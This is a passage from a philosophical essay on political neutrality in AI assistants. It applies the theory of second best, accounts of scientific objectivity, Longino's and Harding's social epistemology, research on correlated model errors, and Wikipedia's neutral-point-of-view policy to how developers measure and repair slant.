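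Wiens adds that philosophers often apply the theorem to the wrong kind of failure. It applies when a condition that makes up the ideal state is not met, not when a background assumption used to work out the ideal is false. The theorem does not apply to a model just because human raters have political opinions, but it could apply if the model's sources have an unavoidable tilt, because untilted sources are part of the ideal.

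Hammerton and Patra point out in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that the theorem applies only to quantities that vary smoothly, and does not hold when each quantity contributes to the total independently of the others.

Whether two biases are independent can depend on who encounters them. Suppose the sources have a slant of 4 that the developer cannot change, the wording has a slant of *w*, and harm is measured by squaring the slant, so that large slants count for more. For users who read whole answers, the harm is (4 + *w*)², and the best value of *w* is −4. But some users only ask for links, and others only ask the assistant to edit their own text. For these two groups together, the harm is 4² + *w*², and the best value is 0. If the three groups are equally large, the total harm is proportional to (4 + *w*)² + 4² + *w*², which is lowest when *w* is −2. If *w* is currently −3, removing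 the wording bias would raise this total from 26 to 32, but reducing the bias to −2 would lower it to 24.

A developer who deliberately kept a tilt of −2 would give up neutrality of aim to achieve neutrality of effect. The tilt would also simply be a fault once somebody improved the sources.

### Close in features, far in value

The philosopher Robert Goodin brought the theory into debates about political ideals. In *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995), he argued that people can seldom fully realise all their ideals at once, and that when they can't, those ideals may be poor guides to choosing among imperfect worlds. In *The Bioethics of Second Best* (2012), he imagines a buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but cannot get one. A new silver Toyota has two of the three features the buyer wants and a week-old black Jaguar has none, yet the buyer would probably prefer the Jaguar.

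Goodin also quotes an example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. As Margalit describes it, the Catholic Church regards the life of a nun as ideal for a woman, but accepts that most women cannot give up sexuality and motherhood. For them, the second-best life is to become a mother, which looks quite different from the ideal, rather than a nun with a relaxed attitude to chastity. An assistant that cannot discuss an election without favouring one candidate might likewise do better to link to both campaigns' websites than to attempt a loosely balanced summary.

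Goodin gives two reasons why a partial step can make things worse. One is "suboptimisation", or doing well on some of the things one cares about while ignoring the rest. The other is that these things affect one another, as when better education makes people healthier and better health helps them keep a job.

Hammerton and Patra find the car example less clear than it looks. If the buyer cares about luxury, it is odd to call the Toyota the closest option. Goodin does not say whether the mistake is misjudging which option is closest or assuming that the closest option is the best.

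If neutrality depends on net slant, fixing only the rent-control assistant's wording never brought it closer to neutral, and the developer's mistake was to count faults. People who defend approximation can say that many of the standard examples also measure closeness to the ideal wrongly. Sen, the economist and philosopher, observed that someone who prefers red wine to white would not want a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red than white wine is. A drinker who knows why they like red wine would not think the mixture was an improvement on white. This defence is weaker when people understand the ideal but not how its parts affect one another, as is usually the case for someone adjusting a large model.

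### When one fault hides another

Hammerton and Patra use two medical cases, adapted from the philosopher David Estlund, to show how interaction works. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs a rub and some eye drops, and if the pharmacy is out of one, the other is still worth having. Another patient needs one pill for a heart condition and a second to control the first one's severe side effects, so taking just one may be a bad idea.

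Refusals can interact in this way. Suppose an assistant has a rule against writing campaign leaflets and a filter for abusive language that happens to block many of the words tenants use about landlords. Each campaign asks for 100 leaflets.

| Rule against leaflets | Language filter | Leaflets for landlords | Leaflets for tenants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept | Removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
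| Removed | Kept | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Removed | Removed | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The filter makes no difference while the rule is in place, so testing the existing assistant would not reveal the filter's fault. When the developer lifts the rule to serve both campaigns, almost all the remaining refusals affect one of them.

The order of the repairs also matters. A developer who corrects the filter before lifting the rule never creates a gap. For the assistant with tilted sources and wording, however, completely removing either tilt first makes the net slant worse.

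A partial step can also achieve nothing when the benefit depends on reaching a threshold. In another of Hammerton and Patra's examples, an adviser recommends paying $1,000 into a pension because the government will add to it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is the best choice. If it matches only contributions of at least $1,000, the saver gets no government money. Similarly, if a city will distribute an assistant's voter guide only if both campaigns approve it, resolving nine of a campaign's ten objections may achieve no more than resolving none.

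### Whether ideals guide anyone

If the best available model need not resemble a neutral one, perhaps developers should set the ideal aside and compare the models they could build. Sen argued for something like this in political philosophy. As Wiens (2014) recounts in *Against Ideal Guidance*, Sen pointed out that we can tell Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Knowing what perfect justice would be also isn't enough to rank imperfect societies, because they can fall short of it in many ways, and a description of perfection doesn't establish how to weigh those shortfalls.

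The comparison with mountains fits neutrality only partly. We can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing the greatest possible height, but slant is a distance from zero. An evaluator who finds one model at +4 and another at −3 on a scale of opinion cannot say which is less slanted without deciding what zero means. Deciding this requires a standard of equal treatment, though not a full description of a perfect assistant.

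Wiens notes another common reply to Sen, which is that people who want to reach the highest peak, and not just a higher one, do have to know where it is. Wiens still rejects ideals as targets, but for a different reason. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a developer's long-term target should be the best model that anyone could actually build. The developer may hope that this is the one most like a perfectly neutral model, but can confirm it only by first finding out what the best feasible model is. By then, the developer no longer needs a description of the perfect model.

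In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) accepts that Eva Erman and Niklas Möller's criticisms of the original version of this argument were largely right. The revised argument concerns which principles people should realise, and leaves open which ones they should *try* to realise. Aiming at an ideal might be the most effective way to reach the best feasible result, but Wiens says that anyone who believes this has to compare the likely consequences of aiming at the ideal with those of aiming at something else.

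This concession is compatible with Menon and Stegenga's example of the treasure hunter who walks towards the red rock. But the theory of second best gives us a reason to doubt their assumption that the treasure lies at the reachable spot closest to the rock. In the rent-control example, making one repair seems to bring us closer to the ideal but leaves us worse off than when we started.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus turned Sen's mountains into a landscape of possible societies, where greater height means greater justice. Wiens's *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* (2017) describes how much this picture has shaped the debate. Gaus argues that climbing the nearest hill can lead people away from the highest mountain. An essay published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, presents the choice as one between "just go up" and a bet that distant benefits will make up for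 immediate moral losses. In a forthcoming paper, Wiens, Hankins and Muldoon accept that this trade-off exists but argue that philosophers' usual methods are too speculative to show how large it is.

A company could pursue neutrality the wrong way by teaching its assistant to refuse one more divisive topic every month. Each refusal might reduce the measured slant, until the assistant discussed no politics at all. A better assistant would help people on every side, but it would make some one-sided mistakes during development. Developers can make many of those mistakes in private tests, which gives them an advantage over a country that has to live under a new constitution to try it out.

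Estlund defends high standards without claiming that people should always move towards them. In *Utopophobia* (2014), he argues that a theory of justice is not mistaken just because people will never live up to it. People could behave much better than they ever will, just as he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture but is extremely unlikely to. Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody has to meet a standard beyond their abilities, so his defence covers only standards that people can meet but won't. It applies to a company that could afford better testing but declines to pay for it, but not to the forms of neutrality that are impossible in principle.

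Estlund also concedes that partial improvements can do damage. A society of highly impartial people might do best without certain schemes for compensating victims of injustice, since these can encourage people to think selfishly. Abolishing the schemes in a society of ordinary people would bring it closer to the ideal but could be a disaster. Similarly, a perfectly neutral assistant would need no warning about its political leanings, but removing the warning from a slanted one would mislead its users.

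Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, similarly treats an ideal as a map for long-term progress, while accepting that putting Rawls's principles of justice into practice now might be disastrous. The same approach seems right for neutrality. Developers can use the ideal to identify which differences in treatment call for an explanation, but they need evidence about the particular model to decide which difference to remove first.

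### A case where coming closer always helps

Moving closer to an ideal does not always risk making things worse. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel asks when imperfectly rational people benefit from coming closer to perfect rationality. She focuses on coherence, which requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50 per cent confident that it won't, although the two figures should add up to 100. If they pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, they lose 20 cents whatever happens.

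We can measure the inaccuracy of the two beliefs by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the results.

| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 20 cents | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 65% and 45% | 10 cents | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

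The first three rows follow the straight line to the nearest coherent beliefs. Every step along it reduces the certain loss and makes the person more accurate, whether or not it rains. The last row is also coherent, but reaching it by lowering only the confidence in rain makes the person less accurate if it does rain. Whether the benefit is guaranteed therefore depends on the path and on the measure, since both paths remove the certain loss but only the first always improves accuracy.

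The assistant with tilted sources and wording has a safe path of the same kind. If the developer halves both tilts at once, they become +2 and −1.5, and the net slant falls from 1 to 0.5. Cutting both tilts by the same proportion always cuts the net slant by that proportion. But the developer has to know about both faults and be able to adjust both, and people usually face a second-best problem because they lack that knowledge or that ability.

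### What a developer has to check

In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz suggests three conditions for the achievable state closest to the ideal to also be the best achievable one: we describe the options by features that are valuable in themselves, each feature contributes separately to the total, and more of each feature is better. The last condition can fail on its own. If a feature is ideal at 7 but cannot go above 6, its best achievable value might be 2 rather than 6. For example, a full account of a minority's religious objection to a law might be best, but if there is room for only part of it, a link to the group's own statement could be fairer than a shortened version that leaves out the main premise.

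A partial step towards neutrality is safe when a developer measures everything that matters about the slant, the faults do not offset or hide one another, and a partial repair is better than none. Equal help with essays may come close to meeting these conditions. If an assistant writes worse essays for one side in ten subjects, and different people use it for each subject, improving the essays in one subject does no harm in the other nine.

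When faults might interact, the developer has to test the whole repaired model as well as the part that changed. This means measuring the slant with each fault corrected alone and with several corrected together, separately for groups who use the assistant in different ways. The developer must also record any bias left in place because it offsets another, so that whoever fixes the second knows to remove the first. Goodin suggests preferring choices that still work when circumstances change. By that standard, an assistant with two small faults may be better than one with two large faults that happen to cancel.

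Testing every combination of corrections soon becomes impractical. Ten known faults, each corrected or left alone, give 1,024 versions of a model. Testing only the original, each correction alone and every pair reduces this to 56 versions, but would miss a slant that appears only when the developer makes three particular corrections together. A developer that cannot test more than this can still release the corrections a few at a time and keep the previous version ready in case one side starts getting worse answers.

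## The several meanings of scientific objectivity

A developer who tests whether a repair has made a model less slanted wants a result that people on both sides can trust. Scientists call such results objective. Philosophers of science used to define an objective claim either as one that describes the world as it is, undistorted by anyone's point of view, or as one based on research that nobody's moral or political values had influenced. Koskinen reports in *Values and Objectivity* that they now reject both accounts almost unanimously. Nobody can compare a description with the world as it is apart from all descriptions, and most specialists think values have a proper role in research. Many who kept the word concluded that it has several meanings, and that a result can be objective in one sense but not another.

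### Douglas's eight senses

The philosopher Heather Douglas drew up an influential list of the meanings of objectivity in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004). She left out any meaning that nobody can check in practice, such as knowledge independent of all human knowers, and sorted the remaining eight by where people would look to check them.

| Where to look | Sense | What makes a result objective | Example |
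|---|---|---|---|
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | People can use it reliably as a tool | Scientists use electrons to make images of other things |
| Dealings with the world | Convergent | Different methods lead to it | A birdwatcher identifies a bird by its colouring and its song |
| One person's reasoning | Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | A researcher reports a finding she had hoped to disprove |
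| One person's reasoning | Value-free | Values play no part at all | A toxicologist ignores even how harmful a mistake would be |
| One person's reasoning | Value-neutral | The reasoning is balanced across a range of values | A review of research on factory pollution favours neither jobs nor health |
| How a group works | Procedural | Anyone who follows the procedure gets it | A multiple-choice test gets the same mark from every examiner |
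| How a group works | Concordant | People who judge separately agree on it | Several observers describe an event in the same way |
| How a group works | Interactive | It survives open argument | Scientists share their data and work out why they disagree |

Each sense comes in degrees, and none guarantees another. All examiners will give a pupil's multiple-choice test the same mark, but someone with values of their own decided what pupils ought to know and how many correct answers they need to pass. A researcher who doesn't care how an experiment turns out can still trust a faulty instrument.

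People often confuse the three senses that concern reasoning. Suppose a town asks three scientists whether fumes from a paint factory cause asthma. The first wants the factory closed and leaves out two studies that found no effect, so her report is not detached. The second considers all the studies, but will say that the fumes cause asthma once he is 70 per cent sure, because he thinks sick children are worse than an unnecessary filter. He is detached but not value-free. The third knows that parents would act at 70 per cent certainty and the factory's workers only at 90, so she sets her threshold at 80. She aims at value-neutrality, although values still determine her threshold.

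Douglas would drop the value-free sense and keep the other two. Values must not replace evidence, but someone has to decide which mistakes would be worse, and scientists who hide such decisions make them harder to examine. She describes value-neutrality as "reflectively centrist". It suits disputes with no clearly better position, such as those between the needs of present and future generations. She does not recommend it when one end of the range of views is racist or sexist.

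Douglas also says that a value-neutral overview takes no sides, which is different from taking a middle position. The third scientist did take a position, and both the parents and the workers could object to it. She could avoid this by deferral, reporting how likely it is that the fumes cause asthma and leaving the threshold to others. Excluding racist values also requires a judgment about which views belong in the range, and Douglas defends that judgment on moral grounds.

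### How the standard changed

The meaning of objectivity has also changed. Medieval philosophers used "objective" for things as they appear to the mind, which is closer to what people now call subjective. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the modern ideal through scientific atlases, collections of images that teach scientists what to look for in their field.

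American Scientist (2008) recounts the history in a review of the book. Eighteenth-century naturalists pursued "truth to nature". They had artists leave out the quirks of individual specimens and show the underlying type, so drawings of snowflakes were perfectly symmetrical. By the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists feared that they were imposing their own expectations on nature, so they turned to "mechanical objectivity", using cameras and other instruments to record each specimen with as little human intervention as possible. Photographs showed that real snowflakes are never perfectly proportioned. In the twentieth century, many scientists accepted that they could not remove the observer altogether and relied on "trained judgment", as when laboratory staff learn to interpret particle tracks in photographs.

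According to *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), the newer ideals supplemented the older ones rather than replacing them. Bird field guides, for example, still show an ideal member of each species. An illustrator who corrects a snowflake's lopsided arm gains truth to nature but loses mechanical objectivity. Whether the picture has become more objective depends on which standard is chosen.

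Developers face a similar choice. A template that gives each party three sentences leaves little room for anyone's judgment. A trained editor might notice that one party's policy takes five sentences to explain properly. Replacing the template with the editor's judgment would be more objective in the sense of trained judgment but less so in the mechanical sense.

### Objectivity as protection against error

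Koskinen (2018), in *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, argues that these senses, though very different, share a function. When people call something objective, they mean that they rely on it and that others should too, because it avoids important risks of error that arise from human failings, such as wishful thinking or prejudices that a whole profession shares. Each sense of objectivity identifies one of these risks or a way of reducing it.

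This account is narrower than a general theory of good research. In *Objectivity in contexts* (2020), Koskinen considers a researcher who has overlooked some relevant data but takes them into account as soon as someone mentions them. The study was incomplete, but it would be odd to say the researcher lacked objectivity.

On Koskinen's account, one study can be more objective than another even if nobody can describe a perfectly objective one. A blinded drug trial, for example, is more objective than an otherwise identical trial without blinding. Similarly, a developer can make a model's answers more trustworthy by removing one source of error, without knowing what an error-free answer would look like.

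Two studies are harder to compare when each has a safeguard that the other lacks. Koskinen accepts that the account does not settle which risks are important or which safeguards work, and that researchers can disagree about both. Evaluators therefore still have to decide how much weight to give each safeguard, the same problem they have when one model is better on framing and another on refusals.

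A safeguard can also fail in a new setting. Primatologists of the 1950s probably did fairly well on procedural objectivity, since replacing one with another would seldom have changed the findings. But nearly all shared male-centred assumptions, so their agreement was no evidence that the field was free of bias.

Anthropologists worried about shared bias earlier. Their safeguard is to withhold judgment on the beliefs they study, which resembles the neutrality people want from an AI assistant. An ethnographer in Siberia who hears that birds leave in autumn by slipping under the edge of the sky tries to understand the claim rather than correct it.

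Koskinen thinks this works only when the researchers are distant enough from the people they study. Once those people join the research team, their colleagues have to assess their claims like anyone else's. Some Indigenous researchers also object to having their knowledge treated as an interesting object of study instead of as a way of finding things out. The historian Hasok Chang similarly calls neutrality in the history of science "a judgmental stance disguised as non-judgement", because historians have already judged which parts of past science are worth studying.

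An assistant that begins every answer about a religious teaching with "believers hold that" has the same difficulty. The phrase suits a student writing an essay about the religion, but a believer who wants to discuss whether the teaching is true may feel that the assistant has declined to take the teaching seriously.

### Hacking's advice to name the fault

In *Let's not talk about objectivity*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2015) wanted people to stop discussing objectivity in general. He argued that it is "the proclaimed absence of this or that vice" rather than a virtue. He called "objective" an elevator word, meaning that it makes a discussion more abstract without helping anyone settle it. People can investigate whether to trust medical research funded by drug companies, but asking what scientific objectivity is does not help them do so.

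The editors of the book containing Hacking's essay, who summarise his argument in their *Introduction*, challenged him with a real case. Some witnesses at a Canadian public inquiry into the decline of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River had spoken of objectivity. Hacking searched thousands of pages from the inquiry and at first found only 14 documents containing the word, two of which merely cited philosophers' articles. When the salmon farmers praised their expert's objectivity, they meant that he did not quote selectively or speculate, as they accused the opposing expert of doing, and they could have said so without using the word.

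Koskinen agrees with Hacking that objectivity is the absence of something harmful, but doubts that "vice" is the right word for a bias that researchers do not know they have. Their practical advice is similar, since both focus on particular ways of going wrong.

Hacking's advice would improve many complaints about AI models. "This assistant isn't neutral" starts an argument about what neutrality is, while "this assistant wrote 100 leaflets for landlords and only 60 for tenants" identifies something to repair. But people can name only the faults they have noticed. The primatologists of the 1950s could have corrected every fault on their list and still missed the most important one. A general word such as "objectivity" or "neutrality" is useful when it prompts people to ask outsiders what their list is missing.

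### Which senses apply to a language model

Douglas's senses of objectivity describe people and their methods, so they do not all apply to a model in the same way. In the city voting on rent control, value-neutrality applies most directly to an assistant's answers. Readers can check whether an answer assumes that tenants' security matters more than landlords' property rights, or the reverse.

Detachment is harder to check because it concerns how someone reached a conclusion. A developer can look for a lack of detachment in a model without deciding whether the model has wishes. They could give it two equally good studies, one whose finding pleases tenants' groups and one whose finding pleases landlords, and see whether it questions the methods of only one.

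Convergent and manipulable objectivity apply to an assistant's factual claims. If the assistant reports that rents fell by 3 per cent after a similar law, tax records and a survey of tenants can each support the figure. If it writes a program to calculate the maximum legal rent, people can run it and use the results. Neither sense applies to the claim that rents *ought* to fall, because nobody can measure that claim in two ways or use it as a tool.

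The three group senses apply mainly to the procedures for training and testing models. A fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule should give much the same result whoever runs it, if they ask each question often enough to average out the model's random choice of words. The result will still reflect the values of whoever chose the questions and the pass mark. Tenants and landlords could also score the answers separately to see whether they agree, or argue about the scores until they find out why their scores differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses Douglas's interactive sense to support recruiting a more diverse group of people to give the feedback that shapes models.

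Value-free objectivity does not apply to a model as a whole. Developers train assistants to give the answers that people prefer, and without values, there would be no reason to prefer one answer to another. A developer can still remove bifurcation points from particular factual inferences, as Menon and Stegenga recommend for science.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

When scientists who work separately reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it, but Douglas warns that the strength of this evidence depends on how independent their methods are. Suppose three witnesses are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same newspaper and so always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single witness.

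Models trained on similar text are in some ways like those newspaper readers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. With three wrong options, random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time, but the models agreed substantially more often. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, as did more accurate models.

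*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

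A standard formula expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of φ, the models are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.38, nine models are worth about 2.2, and adding more can't raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. These figures are close to those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested a panel of nine models on three datasets. The best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 0.2 points on the third.

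Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two answers was better, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This differs from the finding of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that sharing a developer increases agreement, perhaps because the tasks were different.

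Models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the question is flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this possibility alongside shared biases from training. Researchers can investigate such cases when a question has a correct answer, but there is often no answer key for political slant. If every assistant describes rent control as "price controls", an evaluator who only compares the assistants with one another will notice nothing unusual.

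Scientists can share a bias too, as the primatologists did, so the difference is partly one of degree. But scientists can introduce a new instrument or kind of evidence, whereas a tenth model trained on similar text mostly repeats what the other nine learned. The evaluator would learn more from the city's rent records, or from asking tenants and landlords to read the answers.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

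On factual questions, the comparison with science supports neutral procedures. An assistant should judge both sides' claims by the same standards of evidence, but its conclusions need not be neutral if the evidence favours one side.

The comparison gives less support to neutrality on questions of value. Koskinen's account concerns risks of error, and an assistant can make errors in a dispute about values, for example by misreporting what tenants want or leaving out the landlords' main argument. But whether recommending a limit on rents is a mistake may depend on whether value judgments can be true or false. Koskinen notes that philosophers of science rarely draw on the large literature in ethics on whether objective moral values exist.

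Douglas suggests that values may themselves be objective, in the interactive sense, if a diverse group agrees on them after much debate. That might cover the rule that medical researchers need their subjects' consent, but it does not help with rent control, which people have debated for years without agreeing.

Burch and Furman (2019) extend Koskinen's account to the law, where judges must make practical decisions as well as establish facts. But a judge applies laws that already bind both parties, while tenants and landlords arguing about rent control disagree about what the law should be. Value-neutrality is the only one of Douglas's eight senses of objectivity that directly supports staying out of that disagreement, and she recommends it only for disputes she considers legitimate. A developer who wants an assistant to be neutral about rent control therefore needs a reason from outside the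 theory of objectivity, such as respect for the voters' right to decide.

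## Objectivity as a social process

Open argument is one of Douglas's eight senses of objectivity, and the philosopher Helen Longino built a theory on it in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She developed the theory further in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001). In her view, objectivity belongs to communities whose members criticise one another. If she is right, a single language model may not be the kind of thing that can be objective.

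The idea that knowledge depends on criticism predates Longino. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who thought free discussion improves both people's beliefs and their reasons for them, and to Popper, who thought criticism eliminates false theories. Longino added an explanation of why even very careful scientists need critics and what kind of community makes criticism work.

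### How assumptions connect data to conclusions

Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone behave more aggressively. This is evidence that the hormone causes aggression only if we assume that hormones drive behaviour. Someone who assumes that behaviour changes hormone levels can take the same finding as evidence that aggression raises the hormone level. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* calls these claims background assumptions and argues that all reasoning from evidence depends on them.

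Scientists rarely state these assumptions because they take them for granted, so social values can enter their conclusions unnoticed. A researcher who thinks that men are naturally violent may never wonder whether the hormone is an effect rather than a cause. Being more careful won't help much, since people mostly check the assumptions they already doubt. A colleague who doesn't share the assumption is more likely to notice it.

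Once critics have exposed an assumption, the community can keep it as long as it doesn't conflict with the data or the community's other commitments. But members have to admit that the assumption is open to dispute and be less confident in the conclusions that depend on it.

Longino also thinks that people who find a theory's social consequences harmful have a reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well. For example, a commitment to equality is a reason to investigate whether anxiety about performance, rather than genes, explains racial differences in IQ scores. Menon and Stegenga want to remove the influence of values from scientific inference, while Longino wants scientists with a wider range of values. An assistant that followed her advice would answer a question about the causes of violence by describing research on both families and genes, even if the two could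 not be combined into one account.

### The four conditions

A community can let critics speak and then ignore them. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, therefore sets four conditions for criticism that does its job:

- Venues: there are publicly recognised places, such as journals and conferences, to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Uptake: members respond to criticism, and their beliefs change over time because of it.
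- Public standards: critics and defenders appeal to standards that everyone can see, and people can criticise the standards too.
- Equality of intellectual authority: agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and not from anyone's political or economic power.

Longino later called the last condition "tempered" equality. It creates "duties of inclusion", but it does not give an untrained person the same authority as a specialist on every matter.

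Communities can meet each condition more or less fully, so objectivity comes in degrees. A field whose journals start publishing replies to their articles has become more objective, even if it has other faults.

### Whose criticism deserves an answer

In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino wrote that communities must cultivate dissenting voices as well as tolerate them. In 2011, Hicks first raised the problem that this duty seems to include cultivating racist scientists, and *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* returns to it. Longino's defenders usually reply that uptake applies to critics too, so race scientists who ignore objections to their work have lost their claim to a hearing. Longino criticises creationists on the same ground.

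Hicks finds this reply inadequate. Only people with specialist knowledge can judge whether race scientists have answered their critics, and the race scientists would dispute the verdict. More importantly, people object to Nazi scientists because they are Nazis, and would still object if these scientists replied politely to every criticism. Hicks would exclude them for their moral views and accepts that this is not value-neutral. The philosopher Kristina Rolin instead appeals to tempered equality, which racists violate by denying other people intellectual authority because of who those people are.

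Excluding views on moral grounds is risky for a developer who wants a neutral assistant. Few people would complain if the developer excluded Nazi views, but under the same rule its staff could exclude either side of the abortion debate if they found that side odious enough. The uptake test is harder to apply, but people with different moral views can all use it.

Answering dissenters can also be a burden. In *Inclusion and Objectivity*, Levisohn (2001) discusses Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose doubts about the cause of AIDS brought attention to a few researchers who denied that HIV causes it. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) note that dissent about climate change and evolution has confused the public and forced scientists to spend resources on replies. Longino's conditions limit this burden by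 requiring critics to take account of the replies they receive, so scientists don't have to keep answering someone who only repeats an objection. An assistant can likewise state plainly that HIV causes AIDS, because researchers have answered the objections.

Longino also says that a community must respond only to criticism that bears on its goals. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, points out that this conflicts with her view that those goals should be open to criticism. For example, some feminist economists criticize mainstream economics for neglecting unpaid work such as raising children. Mainstream economists could reply that they are not trying to explain unpaid work. Longino's relevance requirement would support this reply, but her view that goals should be open to criticism would not.

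Lari resolves the conflict by separating two discussions. Criticism of a particular theory of prices has to bear on what the theory is for, while critics debating what economics should study can appeal to the broader goals of science. AI companies need both discussions too. One user may complain that an assistant broke its developer's rule on political questions, and another that the rule itself favours one side. If a company considers only the first kind of complaint, users have no way to challenge its rules.

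Under tempered equality, people earn a place in the discussion through expertise, so someone has to decide who the experts are. Miller and Pinto observe in *Epistemic Equality* that on a new or disputed subject, this decision itself takes expertise, which leads to an infinite regress. Using credentials instead can exclude people who know something important. After the Chernobyl accident, radiation specialists predicting how the fallout would decay dismissed what farmers knew about the local soil and where their sheep grazed.

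Miller and Pinto give up on finding an exact test of expertise. They would add three kinds of people to the recognised experts: members of disempowered groups, people with expertise but no credentials, and people with a stake in the outcome. Someone still has to decide which groups are relevant, so the circularity remains. But it does less harm, because letting in a critic with nothing to add wastes some time, whereas leaving out the farmers could ruin the forecast.

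Even a community that meets all four conditions can be wrong. If every member shares an assumption, nobody criticises it, and Longino admits that people may trust it more because it has survived. She therefore calls a claim justified in the narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective within the community, and in the broad sense if it has also survived criticism from every perspective outside it. No community can hear from all of those outsiders, since some live too far away and others have not been born yet, so acceptance is always provisional. This is a reasonable reply, since Longino never claimed that criticism guarantees truth, but it gives communities little guidance on which outsiders to look for.

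### Harding's strong objectivity

Sandra Harding, another feminist philosopher, did give such advice. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that the usual scientific methods can catch one researcher's prejudices but not those that nearly all researchers share. If scientists wait for someone to challenge a shared belief, it is a matter of luck whether anyone does. She advises scientists to seek "strong objectivity" by critically examining their own social position and starting their research from the lives of marginalised people.

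Harding borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for homes, children and the sick, which frees many men for abstract work. Those men may come to think of care as something women do naturally rather than as labour. Researchers who start from women's lives will ask why women do this work and how that affects the economy. Men can ask these questions too, and the answers may lie in what policymakers do. Harding claims that marginalised lives are good places to begin research, but she doesn't claim that marginalised people are always right.

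Harding and Longino agree that social values can improve science, but Longino does not rank the perspectives that should take part. Ranking them would be a problem for a developer who wants neutrality, because political opponents disagree about who is marginalised. A conservative Christian in San Francisco and a gay teenager in a small conservative town might both say that people around them ignore their point of view. If the developer deferred to either of them, the assistant would not be neutral. However, the developer could test the assistant with questions from both without deciding the right answers in advance. According to Harding's *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, researchers need strong objectivity when they are too much alike and have little contact with democratic movements. Both conditions could easily apply to a company whose staff went to the same universities and vote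 the same way.

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) applies Harding's idea to language models. They argue that "biased" always means biased relative to some standard, and that nothing supplies the standard when people use a model for general conversation. They would rather ask what position a model's answers come from. That position builds up in layers, from the training text and later adjustments to the developer's instructions, the application and the conversation itself. They distinguish the position of a model's creators from the one they intend it to have and the one it actually has. A company with left-leaning staff might intend its assistant to be centrist and find that it leans right on trade.

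This is a useful way to locate a fault, but their objection to the word "bias" goes too far. They say that discussions of ideology have no "counterfactual output" to compare with a model's answer. A tester can produce one by asking for the same essay from the opposite side. The comparison requires only that both sides should get equally good help. Describing a model's position accurately also requires some agreement about where the other positions lie, so it doesn't avoid the disputes that make neutrality hard to measure.

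### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia has tried to achieve neutrality through large-scale criticism. Under its "neutral point of view" policy, editors must present all significant views fairly and in proportion, without taking sides or stating seriously contested claims as facts. They must not overstate the support for fringe views, so the policy does not require equal space for every view.

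In most respects, Wikipedia meets Longino's conditions well. Editors can object to an article on its discussion page and see every change in its history. The policies are public, and editors argue about those too. Editors don't need credentials to take part, but research suggests that they are disproportionately Western, young, white and male.

Wikipedia editors judge how much space a view deserves by its prominence in reliable sources, so many disputes are about which sources are reliable. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has built a rival encyclopedia, complains that Wikipedia accepts established media as valid sources and so repeats their slant. In Lari's terms, this criticizes the standard itself, so showing that an article follows the standard does not answer it.

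Revision may make articles more neutral. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia's articles on American politics with articles on the same topics in the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They measured slant by counting phrases that one party's politicians use more than the other's. According to Quartz's *Wikipedia's not as biased as you might think*, "civil rights" counted as Democratic and "border security" as Republican. Wikipedia's early articles leaned more towards the Democrats than Britannica's did and were more biased, but the difference had disappeared among the quarter of articles with the most revisions.

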